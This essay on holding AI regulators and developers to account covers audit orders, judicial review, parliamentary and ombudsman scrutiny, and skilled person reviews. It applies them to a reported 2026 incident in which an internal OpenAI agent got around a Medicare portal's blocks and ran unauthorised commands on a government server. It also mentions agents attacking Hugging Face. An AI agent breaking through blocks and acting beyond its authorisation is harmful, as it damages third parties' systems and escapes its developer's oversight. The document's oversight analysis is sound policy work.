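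In 2016 the same court annulled a demand for information from the cement company HeidelbergCement because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely. An audit order should be based on specific evidence, which would also help the order survive this kind of challenge.

Before European Commission officials inspected the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, their superiors told them about a separate suspicion that the inspection order did not mention. The officials found documents about it, and the Commission used them to justify two more inspections. The Court of Justice annulled both in 2015. Auditors who find something unexpected should have the order widened before pursuing it.

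**Proportionality.** When the grocery inquiry finally took place, it recommended a competition test for planning applications for large stores, which Tesco challenged. The investigators had received about 700 submissions and held some 80 hearings (Competition Appeal Tribunal, 2009), but Tesco won because they had not properly weighed the test's costs against its likely benefits. An AI regulator should record why a narrower audit would not answer its question.

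Confidentiality is a reason to control how auditors see sensitive material rather than to withhold it. In 2020, Meta objected that the European Commission's search terms would capture employees' medical and family details. A judge suspended part of the demand for documents until the two sides had a secure way to examine sensitive ones, and the Commission set up a virtual data room. The General Court rejected Meta's challenge in May 2023. A similar room could protect model weights or security plans during an audit.

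American courts demand less evidence at this stage. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency with the necessary legal authority has been able to demand relevant records just to check that a company is obeying the law. But a company can ignore a Federal Trade Commission subpoena until a judge enforces it. The Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that a company must normally have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before it is penalized for refusing an inspection of business records on its premises. A developer could also argue that an order was retaliation. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand for records from Media Matters, a media watchdog, after finding that the agency was probably punishing the group for its reporting.

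Whether the audit continues during such a challenge may matter more than who wins. Suing the Commission in the EU courts does not suspend its decision unless a judge orders otherwise, and section 179 sets the same rule for British market references. The rule did not help the CMA once the tribunal had quashed its reference. Maddock-Jones's *CMA wins high court appeal in Apple case* reports that the investigation stayed on hold even after the CMA won on appeal, in case Apple went to the Supreme Court. The CMA said it was ready to reopen the investigation, and it did so in January 2024, about ten months after the tribunal's ruling.

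An AI law should let the audit continue by default and allow a judge to seal only the disputed material. A developer can't make auditors forget a trade secret, so it needs some protection before they see one. But a long pause can do equally irreversible harm, because the developer may retire the model or lose staff who remember what happened. Preserving the records and continuing to audit the undisputed parts would limit both kinds of harm.

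### Wording that lets a court review inaction

Small differences in a statute can decide whether a court will hear a complaint about inaction. Under the *Enterprise Act 2002*, for example, the regulator may choose whether to refer a market but had a duty to refer certain mergers, according to the Act's explanatory notes. In 2003 the OFT cleared a merger between two suppliers of hospital software, iSoft and Torex. A rival, IBA Health, persuaded the tribunal to quash the decision within a month by arguing that the OFT had misapplied its duty.

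| Wording for an AI statute | What a complainant could probably get from a court |
|---|---|
| The regulator "may" investigate | Very little in the United States; in Britain and the EU, a check on the reasons and the procedure |
| The regulator "shall" keep frontier models safe | Usually nothing, because the duty is too general |
| The regulator "shall" decide within 30 days | An order to decide, but not to order an audit |
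| The regulator "shall" give written reasons that address the evidence | A fresh decision if the reasons are missing or inadequate |
| Named complainants may challenge a refusal or delay | A hearing without a long dispute over who may sue, if they also meet any constitutional requirement |
| The regulator "shall" order an audit if specified facts exist | An order to carry out the audit, if the facts are clear |

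A law that says a regulator "shall" act doesn't help if the regulator controls the event that triggers the duty. Under American law, the FDA "shall" withdraw approval of an animal drug if it finds, after a hearing, that the drug is not shown to be safe. Environmental groups sued the FDA over its handling of antibiotics in animal feed, a use that had worried the agency since the 1970s. In 2014 an appeals court held that the FDA could choose not to hold the hearing, so the duty never arose. The Supreme Court has never given complete guidelines for reviewing agency inaction, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*.

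The trigger should therefore be a fact that someone outside the regulator can establish, such as a referral from an auditor or an AI agent's intrusion into another company's systems. If every audit were compulsory, a regulator with twelve technical staff would have to audit cases in the order people sued. It would be better to require the regulator to make a decision and give reasons in every serious case, but to require an audit only for a short list of events. Even then, the regulator should be able to decline an audit if it publishes a good reason, such as that another body has already done one.

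### How long cases take

Court challenges to an agency's failure to act can take years, while Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. The petition in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* dates from October 1999. The agency took almost four years to reject it, and the Supreme Court did not rule until April 2007.

| Dispute | Period measured | Approximate length | Major releases in that time |
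|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery market | Application to quashing of the refusal | 1 month | Fewer than 1 |
| iSoft and Torex merger | OFT's decision to appeal ruling | 3.5 months | About 1 |
| Apple and the CMA | Reference to appeal ruling | 12 months | 3 |
| Utah wilderness | Lawsuit to Supreme Court ruling | 4.5 years | About 15 |
| Greenhouse gases | Petition to Supreme Court ruling | 7.5 years | 24 |
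| American Action Network | Complaint to dismissal of CREW's direct suit | 10 years | More than 30 |

These cases are not a random sample, since famous judgments tend to come from disputes that went through several courts. The grocery case was quick partly because the OFT gave in. The software merger is more encouraging because the OFT contested the case, and two courts still ruled in less time than a developer typically takes to release its next major model. Specialist judges already knew the field and had only one short decision to review.

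An AI statute could reproduce those conditions by sending challenges to a specialist tribunal with a deadline of, say, 28 days. As soon as a complainant applies, the tribunal should also be able to order the developer to keep its records. That order might matter more to the employee than the eventual judgment, because a regulator that loses in court and reconsiders would still have the records to examine.

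## Holding the regulator to account for inaction

Courts consider whether a regulator's refusal to investigate was lawful, while parliamentary committees, public auditors, inspectors general, ombudsmen and statutory inquiries can also consider whether it was sensible. This scrutiny matters because, as Wills concedes in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, supervisors have real power, sometimes with limited accountability. These bodies can't normally order an audit of a developer, but some can demand its documents, and any of them can embarrass a regulator into reopening a case.

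### What each body can do

| Body | What starts its work | Whether it can compel a private company | What follows from its report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary committee (UK, Australia) | Its own decision or a request from Parliament | It can summon witnesses and documents, but struggles to enforce this abroad | Ministers or the regulator normally reply, but need not comply |
| Public auditor | Its own programme or a request from legislators | Usually only where a law or contract gives it access | Legislators question the agency |
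| US inspector general | A complaint, a request from Congress or its own decision | It can subpoena documents | Recommendations to the agency and Congress |
| UK parliamentary ombudsman | A complaint, through an MP, from someone who claims to have suffered injustice | Yes, with powers like a court's | Recommendations, which can include compensation |
| UK statutory inquiry | A minister's decision that events have caused, or could cause, public concern | Yes, and refusal can be a crime | Recommendations, but no ruling on liability |
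| Office for Environmental Protection (UK) | A complaint or its own suspicion | No, unless the company performs public functions | Formal notices, then possibly a court case |

The employee with the computer logs could take them to an inspector general even if the employee had not been harmed. An ombudsman would be less useful, because the employee may not have suffered an injustice to complain about. A public auditor might notice that the regulator takes eight months on an average case but never look at these logs.

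In 2009, less than a year after Bernard Madoff's vast investment fraud collapsed, the inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported on the agency's failure to uncover it. The SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business between 1992 and 2008. Its staff opened several inquiries but never properly checked with outsiders whether his trades had taken place. A regulator that accepts a developer's statement without obtaining the developer's network records makes much the same mistake.

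Inspectors general are vulnerable to the president, however. Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

Ombudsmen and inquiries tend to be slower. The insurer Equitable Life closed to new business in December 2000, and the UK's parliamentary ombudsman did not publish her main report on its regulators until July 2008. Ministers didn't have to follow her recommendations, though they later set aside about £1.5 billion for policyholders. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire of June 2017 published its final report in September 2024.

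A parliamentary committee can get an answer more quickly. In September 2026 a Commons committee criticised the UK Statistics Authority, and by 20 November the authority had accepted the committee's findings, according to the House of Commons' *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026). But the problems had emerged in 2023.

### A duty to investigate one's own failures

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, has a legal duty to investigate its own possible failures. Section 73 of the *Financial Services Act 2012* (2012) sets two conditions:

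1. Something has happened at a regulated firm or fund that indicated a significant failure to protect consumers, or that had or could have had a significant adverse effect on competition or the integrity of the financial system.
2. It might not have happened, or might have done less damage, without a serious failure in the regulatory system or in how the FCA operated it.

The first condition includes events that "could have had" an adverse effect, so the duty can cover near misses. The second condition covers flaws in the law as well as poor decisions. Both would be useful for AI, where a regulator may fail to act because its statute does not cover models in testing.

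The FCA decides whether these conditions appear to be met, which is awkward when its own competence is in question. If the Treasury directs that they appear to be met, the FCA must investigate. If the FCA itself has found that they are met, the Treasury can excuse it from investigating. Section 74 puts a similar duty on the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers for financial soundness. Public spending on a failing firm can also trigger the PRA's duty.

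Section 77 gives the Treasury a broader power, which does not require any suspicion of regulatory failure. If the Treasury considers an investigation to be in the public interest and sees no sign that the regulator has carried out or begun one, it must direct the regulator to investigate. Under section 78 the regulator decides how to proceed, but the Treasury can control the scope, timetable and conduct of the investigation, and can stop it. The regulator must then report the results and any lessons to the Treasury.

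These sections don't require an outside investigator. Part 5 of the Act also lets the Treasury set up a separate independent inquiry in some cases, with power to demand evidence. An AI law should always require an outside investigator for the regulator, and it should leave out the power to stop the investigation. With that power, a minister who had privately encouraged the regulator to drop a case could end the inquiry into why it did.

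### The Gloster report

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold bonds to the public and lent the proceeds to other companies. The FCA had authorised the firm but did not regulate the bonds. In November 2015 a financial adviser wrote to the FCA with detailed concerns about LCF, and the FCA did not act on them. It repeatedly found that LCF had broken advertising rules, but treated each breach as a separate problem. The FCA did not order the immediate withdrawal of LCF's promotional material until December 2018, according to the FCA's *Independent investigation into London Capital & Finance*. LCF entered administration, a form of insolvency, on 30 January 2019. More than 11,000 people had invested about £237 million.

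The Treasury used section 77 in May 2019, and Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, led the investigation. She examined the FCA's conduct from April 2014 to January 2019. Her August 2020 letter to the FCA's chair, *Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation* (Gloster, 2020), set out a revised timetable and the reasons for further delay. The Treasury published her report on 17 December 2020, almost 23 months after LCF failed.

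Gloster concluded that the FCA had not regulated LCF in a way that effectively met its own statutory objectives. She was more cautious about what better regulation would have achieved, and Bond Review's *Takeaways from the Gloster report* quotes her view that it was "at the least, possible" that the FCA could have kept LCF from taking in so much money. A reviewer of an AI regulator would face the same difficulty, because nobody can know whether an earlier audit would have found the fault.

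FCA staff had often set aside warnings because they concerned the unregulated bonds. Evidence about an activity outside a regulator's remit can still show that a company it supervises is unsafe or dishonest, so Gloster wanted staff to consider a firm's whole business when appropriate. An AI regulator could likewise set aside the employee's logs if the agents ran on a model that the developer had not released.

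The FCA apologised and accepted all nine of her recommendations to it, according to its *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation*. MoneyAge's *Independent investigation into the FCA's regulation and supervision of LCF published* reports that the government accepted another four. The government later compensated many bondholders for up to 80 per cent of their investment, capped at £68,000. These were substantial results for a non-binding report, but most of the investors had bought their bonds after the adviser's warning.

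### A watchdog that can take a regulator to court

The Environment Act 2021 created the Office for Environmental Protection, which can investigate public authorities in England and Northern Ireland. Anyone can complain to it that an authority has seriously failed to comply with environmental law, including by unlawfully failing to use a power. Complainants must normally use the authority's own complaints procedure first, but they pay nothing and needn't show that they suffered harm.

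The office first describes the suspected failure in an information notice and asks the authority to explain it. If the office still believes the authority broke the law, it can issue a decision notice with the steps the authority should take. Authorities normally have two months to answer each notice. The office can then ask the High Court to review the case, which can order a remedy, subject to limits that protect third parties and good administration.

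In June 2022 the office began investigating how the environment department, the Environment Agency and the water regulator Ofwat had overseen discharges of untreated sewage. It decided in December 2024 that all three had failed to comply with the law. Two and a half years is far too long for AI, though a statute could shorten the time allowed at each step.

An equivalent for AI would help complainants who can't afford a lawsuit or don't meet a court's conditions for bringing one. But neither it nor those complainants would achieve much against a regulator that "may" investigate but isn't required to.

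### Australia's parliamentary committee

Australia's parliament set up a joint committee on AI in August 2026. In a letter to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also called for a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI and for security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

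Four weeks later, the government announced its plan for a regulator and independent evaluation, which it said was aligned with the committee's advice. The committee may not have changed many minds, however. Senator David Pocock, an independent, said the prime minister's office had marked up the letter before the committee sent it. The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) reports that a senior adviser suggested changes and wrote "fine" beside some passages. The committee's leaders insisted that it was independent. If the committee clears its advice with ministers, it is badly placed to criticise them for inaction.

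The committee had limited leverage over OpenAI. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Toby Walsh, an AI professor, wrote that he was disappointed members hadn't asked Kwon harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the committee's deputy chair then demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied any. Walsh had a point, but so did the deputy chair. Few politicians know what to ask about a failed test environment, so a committee that wants to hold an AI regulator to account needs its own technical staff.

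Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The committee's final report, published in November, contains 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, and that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through other countries' AI safety institutes. The committee recommends limited-use protections for what companies must report about potential unauthorised activity. Regulators could not base penalties on these reports, but could still investigate independently.

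The report also recommends a standing parliamentary committee on AI. The Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* shows that an earlier committee had asked for one too. A standing committee could question the new regulator about closed cases, which a temporary inquiry can't do once it has reported. If the committee also received the evaluators' findings in confidence, it would know if the regulator ignored a warning.

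### A yearly check on auditors' independence

The FRONTIER Act would require the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, to report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the developers. This is a sensible check because developers would hire and pay those auditors. The GAO could examine how much of an auditor's income comes from one developer, or how many of its staff have left to work for that developer.

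The annual report would not have to cover whether the Under Secretary of Commerce had acted on incident reports. Congress could add this to the GAO's work, and should ensure the GAO can see auditors' contracts as well as government files. The bill provides no money for the Under Secretary's office, so the GAO might find that the office lacks the staff to read the reports it receives.

Putting the review in a statute would also make it harder to abolish. The executive branch created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 without the power to subpoena evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, while the board was investigating an intrusion into American telephone networks.

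### Late reviews and fear of blame

Most of these reviews begin after the harm has occurred. They can improve later decisions, but nobody can audit a retired model whose records no longer exist. Hindsight also makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was. If a regulator received 300 alerts and one preceded a disaster, the reviewer will examine that one more closely than the others.

Officials who expect such treatment may open investigations mainly to protect themselves. In England, councils' applications to take children into care rose by roughly a third in the year after the death of a toddler known as Baby P became a national scandal. Some of those children probably needed protection earlier, so the increase does not prove the councils overreacted. But an AI regulator with twelve specialists could not take on a third more cases without neglecting some of them.

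The FCA's thresholds for investigating itself partly reflect this concern. When the FCA published them, its chief executive, Martin Wheatley, warned that a system that removed all risk would be "prohibitively expensive", according to Out-Law. A high threshold is reasonable for a full inquiry that takes years, but it does not rule out a much cheaper check on ordinary decisions.

### A record of closed alerts

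A regulator could record every alert it receives, what it checked, and when and why it made its decision. It could then add outcomes as they emerge. Staff should not be able to alter old entries. The invented entry below shows how a regulator might have recorded the employee's logs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | 2 March: an employee's logs appear to show agents contacting outside machines |
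| Evidence checked | A written statement from the developer; no network records |
| Decision | Closed on 3 August, after 154 days |
| Reason | The developer reports no breach |
| Later outcome | October: another company reports an intrusion from an address in the logs |

By April, anyone reading this record could have seen that the alert had been open for more than 30 days and that nobody had asked for the network records. Without this record, a reviewer might not start looking until October. The record would also protect an official who had checked the network records and closed the case for a good reason.

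The regulator should publish monthly totals, including how many alerts had waited more than 30 days and how many it had closed based only on the developer's word. A public auditor and a parliamentary committee with security clearance should see the full entries. This would preserve most of the confidentiality that supervision depends on.

If the auditor measured only speed, officials would soon learn to close alerts on day 29, so it should also re-examine a random sample. If it checked 30 of the 200 alerts closed in a year and found that the regulator had handled all 30 properly, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the regulator had mishandled no more than 17 of the 200. That limit is loose, but the sample would quickly expose a regulator that mishandled a third of its cases. The auditor should also sample investigations that found nothing, to see whether officials had good reasons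 for opening them.

The Australian government's handling of the Medicare breach suggests that a log should also include each severity rating, who chose it and which other bodies knew about the problem. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's email arrived in a public inbox on 10 September, and staff noticed it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September but rated its impact "low". The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September. The government released these details in late November, after a senator asked for the documents.

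A regulator's log would not have shortened OpenAI's own delay, because the company had documented the breach by 12 August. The regulator can only record what it is told, so a log must be paired with a reporting duty.

If the auditor finds that the regulator closed a serious alert without testing the developer's account, the auditor should be able to send the case back and require a new decision within 14 days. It should also notify the minister who holds the reserve power to order an audit, so that the minister can act while the developer still has the records.

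## Carrying out the order, with one incident followed through each route

Whoever orders an audit has to write down what the auditors should find out, what they may see and what happens if the developer refuses. British financial regulators have issued orders like this for more than 20 years under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. An AI law could copy much of their procedure, but it would also have to work against a company in another country. Australia faced that problem after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026.

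### How skilled person reviews work

A "skilled person" is an outside expert, often from an accountancy, law or consulting firm, who reports on a company to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority. The regulator can commission a report on any matter it could demand information about, if it reasonably needs that information to do its job. It doesn't have to suspect that the company broke a rule. An AI audit order should have to meet a higher standard, because it places a heavier burden on one developer.

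The procedure has five steps:

1. The regulator sends the company a written notice stating what the report must cover.
2. The company hires an expert whom the regulator has approved, or the regulator appoints one itself. The company bears the cost either way.
3. If the company does the hiring, its contract must allow the expert to speak directly to the regulator.
4. Anyone who supplies relevant services to the company must give the expert reasonable help, and a court can order them to.
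5. The regulator receives the report and decides what to do. If the company defies the notice without a reasonable excuse, a court can punish it and its directors as if for contempt.

The fourth step would be especially useful in AI. Developers often rent computers from a cloud provider, which may still have records of a training run after the developer has deleted its own. The power also covers other companies in the same group, so a developer couldn't avoid it by having one subsidiary train the model and another run it.

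Skilled person reviews can still run into delays and limits on publication. In January 2014 the FCA commissioned one into how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated small businesses in financial difficulty. Promontory, a consulting firm, examined 207 customers' cases and delivered its final report in September 2016. The report found widespread mistreatment, but the FCA published only summaries, partly because the law restricts what it can disclose without consent. A parliamentary committee published the full report in February 2018. An AI law should set deadlines and publication rules before the first order is issued.

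### What the order has to settle

The other terms of the order depend on the question the auditors must answer. Auditors could work for years on whether a model is "safe", but they can finish an audit of how an agent left its test environment and why nobody stopped it.

The order should describe the systems it covers by what they did, because the regulator may not know the internal name of an unreleased model. For example, an order covering "every model that has run in this test environment since 1 May" would include a prototype the developer has never mentioned. It would also include a model the developer has since replaced, if a saved copy still exists.

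Developers are most likely to fight over the order's terms on access, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that these can be negotiated. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and looked for combinations of access, queries and network size that worked equally well. Where such combinations exist, a developer that refuses one kind of access can offer more of another.

They also simulated an audit in which the networks tried to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to one of a model's internal layers was crucial, but access to further layers added little. For kinds of lies the networks had not trained on, more access didn't always help, though a larger network still did. An order to find out whether a model deceives its users should therefore demand some access to the internals, but it may not be worth delaying the audit for months to get full access.

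These simulations are a limited guide to drafting. The researchers knew the right answers and could grade their auditors, which a real regulator can't do. Their largest auditing network had 200,000 parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what it would cost to test an agent that works for hours. The simulations also left out documents and logs, which often matter most after an incident because new queries can't show what an agent did last June.

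Auditors can rerun an agent to see how often it misbehaves, but they may need many runs. If they repeat a task 300 times and never see a break-in, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. That bound is too loose if the developer's agents complete billions of runs, because a fault that appears once in a million runs would appear about a thousand times in every billion. For rare faults, auditors will usually learn more by searching the developer's existing records, so the order should cover those records and the computing power to search them.

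The regulator or an independent panel should choose the auditors and recover the cost from the developer. If the developer chose them, auditors who wanted another contract would have a reason to be lenient. The order should set at least two deadlines, such as 30 days for interim findings and 90 for the final report, and require auditors to report any immediate danger as soon as they find it.

Auditors should see sensitive material in a secure room, and the regulator should get the full report. The public version can leave out details that would help an attacker, but the regulator should decide what to cut after hearing from the developer. The order should state the penalty for refusal. Daily fines would be a reasonable start, followed by limits on selling the model if the developer still refuses.

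### When the developer is abroad

After the Medicare breach, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI's Australian team. It then helped arrange a call with the company's security staff in San Francisco, according to Information Age. A local office is useful, but the engineers and records an auditor needs may be elsewhere.

A foreign government can't send inspectors into an office in San Francisco without American consent, and courts generally won't enforce another country's fines. Several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU. When the Dutch authority fined the company in 2024, it said the earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's conduct. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models based outside the EU to appoint a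 representative there. Officials can send an order to that representative, but the engineers are still abroad.

Access to a market is stronger leverage. For years China kept American inspectors from checking the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in those companies' shares after three years without inspections. Two years later the inspectors examined one audit firm from mainland China and one from Hong Kong, and reported that they had received full access. The United States could offer access to the world's largest stock market. Australia has much less to offer, and a developer might withdraw a product rather than let foreign auditors into its systems.

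A ban on sales also works poorly against models that anyone can download. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese firms beyond Britain's jurisdiction develop most leading models, and that increasingly open Chinese models are hard to control once released. A government could stop a company from selling such a model to hospitals, but copies would remain in use.

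A foreign partner may be able to do the audit. According to Piper Alderman, Australia's parliamentary committee would accept this. An American institute might audit OpenAI and share the results, which would also spare the company repeated audits of the same system. But Australia would depend on the partner's priorities and legal powers, and the American government might not want to share what it learned. Australia should at least be able to add its own questions to the partner's audit.

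The Australian government also hopes to attract model training to the country, which it believes would give it more "access and influence", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Officials can inspect a local data centre without asking another government. But a government that has just won a large investment may be reluctant to inspect the site.

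### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal blocked some of the agent's requests and the agent got around the blocks.

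OpenAI later told the government that the agent had run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

Most of the dates below come from Information Age's report on government emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. Day 0 is 18 June in the United States, when it was early on 19 June in eastern Australia.

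| Day | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 June | The agent broke into the portal |
| 55 | 12 August | By this date, OpenAI had documented the breach after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 84 | 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 89 | 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline |
| 93 | 19 September | The prime minister's office, other ministers' offices and the AI Safety Institute heard about the breach |
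| 98 | 24 September | The prime minister announced it |
| 145 | 10 November | The government released the recommendations of its Rapid Review |

The government's first public account was incomplete. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contact with three other websites appeared "entirely normal" because it had obtained only public information. One of the three belonged to the Institute of Health and Welfare, and according to the later timeline, the agent tried to reach non-public data there. An auditor with OpenAI's records could have checked what the agent attempted as well as what it obtained.

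The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the Rapid Review, which made 18 recommendations. The government accepted them all but has withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Piper Alderman reports that the review asked the government to consider compulsory reporting, within set deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. It also proposed exploring legal protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

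Other recommendations would have agencies consider criminal penalties for extreme breaches of regulation and a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

These are mostly proposals to consider new laws. None of the published accounts describes an audit of OpenAI. The taskforce behind the review examined how the government handles such incidents, and a separate forensic investigation looked for other affected government systems. Either could have learned a lot about the website without finding out why the agent ignored a refusal or why OpenAI took almost two months to notice.

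An order aimed at those questions could have used the following terms.

| Term | What the order could have said |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did the agent get around the portal's blocks, and why did OpenAI not notice at the time? |
| Systems | The agent that ran on 18 June, any later version still in use and the software that monitored them, whether released or not |
| Access | The full record of the run, its settings and any alerts; interviews with staff; a saved copy of the model to test on a replica of the portal |
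| Auditors | An independent panel appoints people who have no current work for OpenAI |
| Payment | OpenAI reimburses the regulator, which pays the auditors |
| Deadline | OpenAI preserves the records at once; the auditors give interim findings in 30 days and a final report in 90 |
| Confidentiality | The auditors use a secure room and give the regulator the full report |
| Publication | The regulator publishes a summary within 30 days of the final report |
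| Refusal | Daily fines, then limits on selling OpenAI's models to Australian customers |

Whoever ordered an audit would still need to find auditors. Officials told Information Age that Australia's AI Safety Institute would assess models under the planned law. The head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the plan provided for people to do this work and how anyone would know they were capable.

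### If a regulator had declined on day 84

Australia had no AI regulator in September 2026. Suppose it had one, which also received OpenAI's email and refused the same day to investigate. The refusal might have sounded reasonable, since a briefing for the minister responsible for Services Australia called the incident "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications. Albanese later made the better argument that the direct effects were minor but similar behaviour elsewhere might be more serious.

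The estimates below rest on five assumptions:

1. Australia has an AI version of each route, with the time limits stated for it.
2. Each challenger needs 14 days to prepare after learning of the breach.
3. Ministers and other regulators learn of it on day 93, and everyone else on day 98.
4. Appointing auditors and arranging access takes 21 days after the order.
5. OpenAI cooperates, and no judge suspends the order.

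The last assumption is optimistic, because Apple's court challenge halted a British market investigation for about ten months. A similar halt would push even the fastest audit into the second half of 2027.

**A ministerial override** would be quickest. The minister could order the audit on 3 October, and auditors could begin on 24 October, day 128. OpenAI's email would be strong enough evidence, because in it the company said that its own model had run commands on a government server without permission. The agency's server logs could help confirm this.

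But the government was partly at fault. The portal was an old system with a vulnerability, and Services Australia was slow to notice OpenAI's email. An audit might draw attention to both problems, so the minister responsible for the agency shouldn't decide whether to order one.

**A higher regulator** modelled on the European Data Protection Board could start the audit on 23 November, day 158. Another regulator would object on 3 October, and the board would then have a month to decide, which is the basic limit in EU data protection law. The evidence would have to show that the first regulator left an important question open, for example by never asking for the record of the agent's run. A majority of the board could block the audit if members worried about setting a standard they might not meet themselves.

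That date also assumes that the statute requires the regulator to carry out the board's decision promptly, which EU law did not do in the Irish case. A procedure like the European Banking Authority's would be slower. The authority would have two months to make a recommendation and the regulator another month to comply, so auditors would start on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, even if the authority skipped a preliminary inquiry.

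**A super-complaint** couldn't begin until the public knew about the breach. On 18 September the agency's security chief said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publicise it unless both sides consented. If such an agreement had kept the breach secret for another month, every complaint would have come a month later. Given when the breach was actually announced, a designated consumer or safety group could complain on 8 October. Under the British 90-day limit, the regulator would have until 6 January to reply, and an audit could start on 27 January, day 223. With a 30-day limit, the audit could start on 28 November.

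The prime minister's statement would contain enough facts for a complaint, but the regulator could refuse again and give better reasons. The group could then take its argument to a minister or a court, but it would still not have an audit.

**A court claim** could also begin on 8 October. If a specialist tribunal ruled within 28 days and the regulator made a new decision within 30, auditors could start on 26 December, day 191. The claimant would need evidence about the refusal itself, perhaps that the regulator had treated low damage to the website as proof that the agent was safe. The judges could rule that the claimant had no right to sue. Even if the regulator lost, it could lawfully refuse again.

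In the British grocery case, the tribunal quashed the refusal within a month of the application, but the regulator took about four more months to propose an investigation. At that slower pace, Australian auditors would start in early April 2027, more than nine months after the breach.

| Route | Earliest audit under the assumptions | Evidence needed | Who could block it | What the auditor could see |
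|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial override | 24 October 2026 (day 128) | Reasonable grounds to suspect a serious fault, with specific evidence about OpenAI | The minister, by not acting | Everything listed in the order, including the internal agent |
| Higher regulator | 23 November 2026 (day 158) | An important question that the regulator left unexamined | A majority of the board | Whatever the first regulator has power to demand |
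| Super-complaint | 27 January 2027 (day 223), or 28 November with a 30-day limit | A checkable fact about a suspected fault | The regulator, by publishing reasons for refusing | Whatever the regulator chooses to request; the complainant sees only the published reply |
| Court claim | 26 December 2026 (day 191), or early April at the grocery case's pace | A legal mistake in the refusal | The judges, or the regulator when it decides again | Whatever the regulator requests after its new decision |

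A developer in San Francisco could block any of these audits by refusing access, and the American government could ask it to refuse. The ministerial route has some advantage because ministers can negotiate with Washington or restrict their own government's purchases from the developer.

Only the ministerial audit could have started before the Rapid Review's recommendations came out on 10 November. Its final report, due in late January, would have come too late to inform them, but its interim findings, due on 23 November, could have reached ministers while officials were drafting the legislation planned for 2027.

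Timing also affects what the auditors could find. OpenAI still had usable records of the June run during its August review, but it might not keep them until January or April. Major models appear about every 110 days, so the company might also have replaced the agent before the slower audits began. An order on day 84 to keep the records and a copy of the model would preserve this evidence for all four routes and cost much less than an audit.

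### The 84 days before anyone outside knew

None of these routes could have started before 10 September, because nobody outside OpenAI is known to have connected the company with the breach before then. The portal's logs may have contained traces of the attack, but the agency didn't confirm the vulnerability until after OpenAI's email. Even on the fastest route, almost two-thirds of the time between the breach and the audit would have passed before an outsider could request an audit.

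OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that reporting such breaches was voluntary, and said they would welcome a law that required it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. If the law had required a report within 72 hours of finding a breach, the report would have arrived by 15 August. If everyone had then reacted as quickly as they did, the ministerial audit could have started on 28 September instead of 24 October.

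Finding the breach sooner would have saved even more time. Suppose OpenAI had been required to monitor its agents closely enough to notice the breach within a week, and had then reported it within 72 hours. The regulator would have known by 28 June, 13 days before other OpenAI agents began their attack on Hugging Face. A ministerial audit could have started on 11 August. In reality, OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, one day later.
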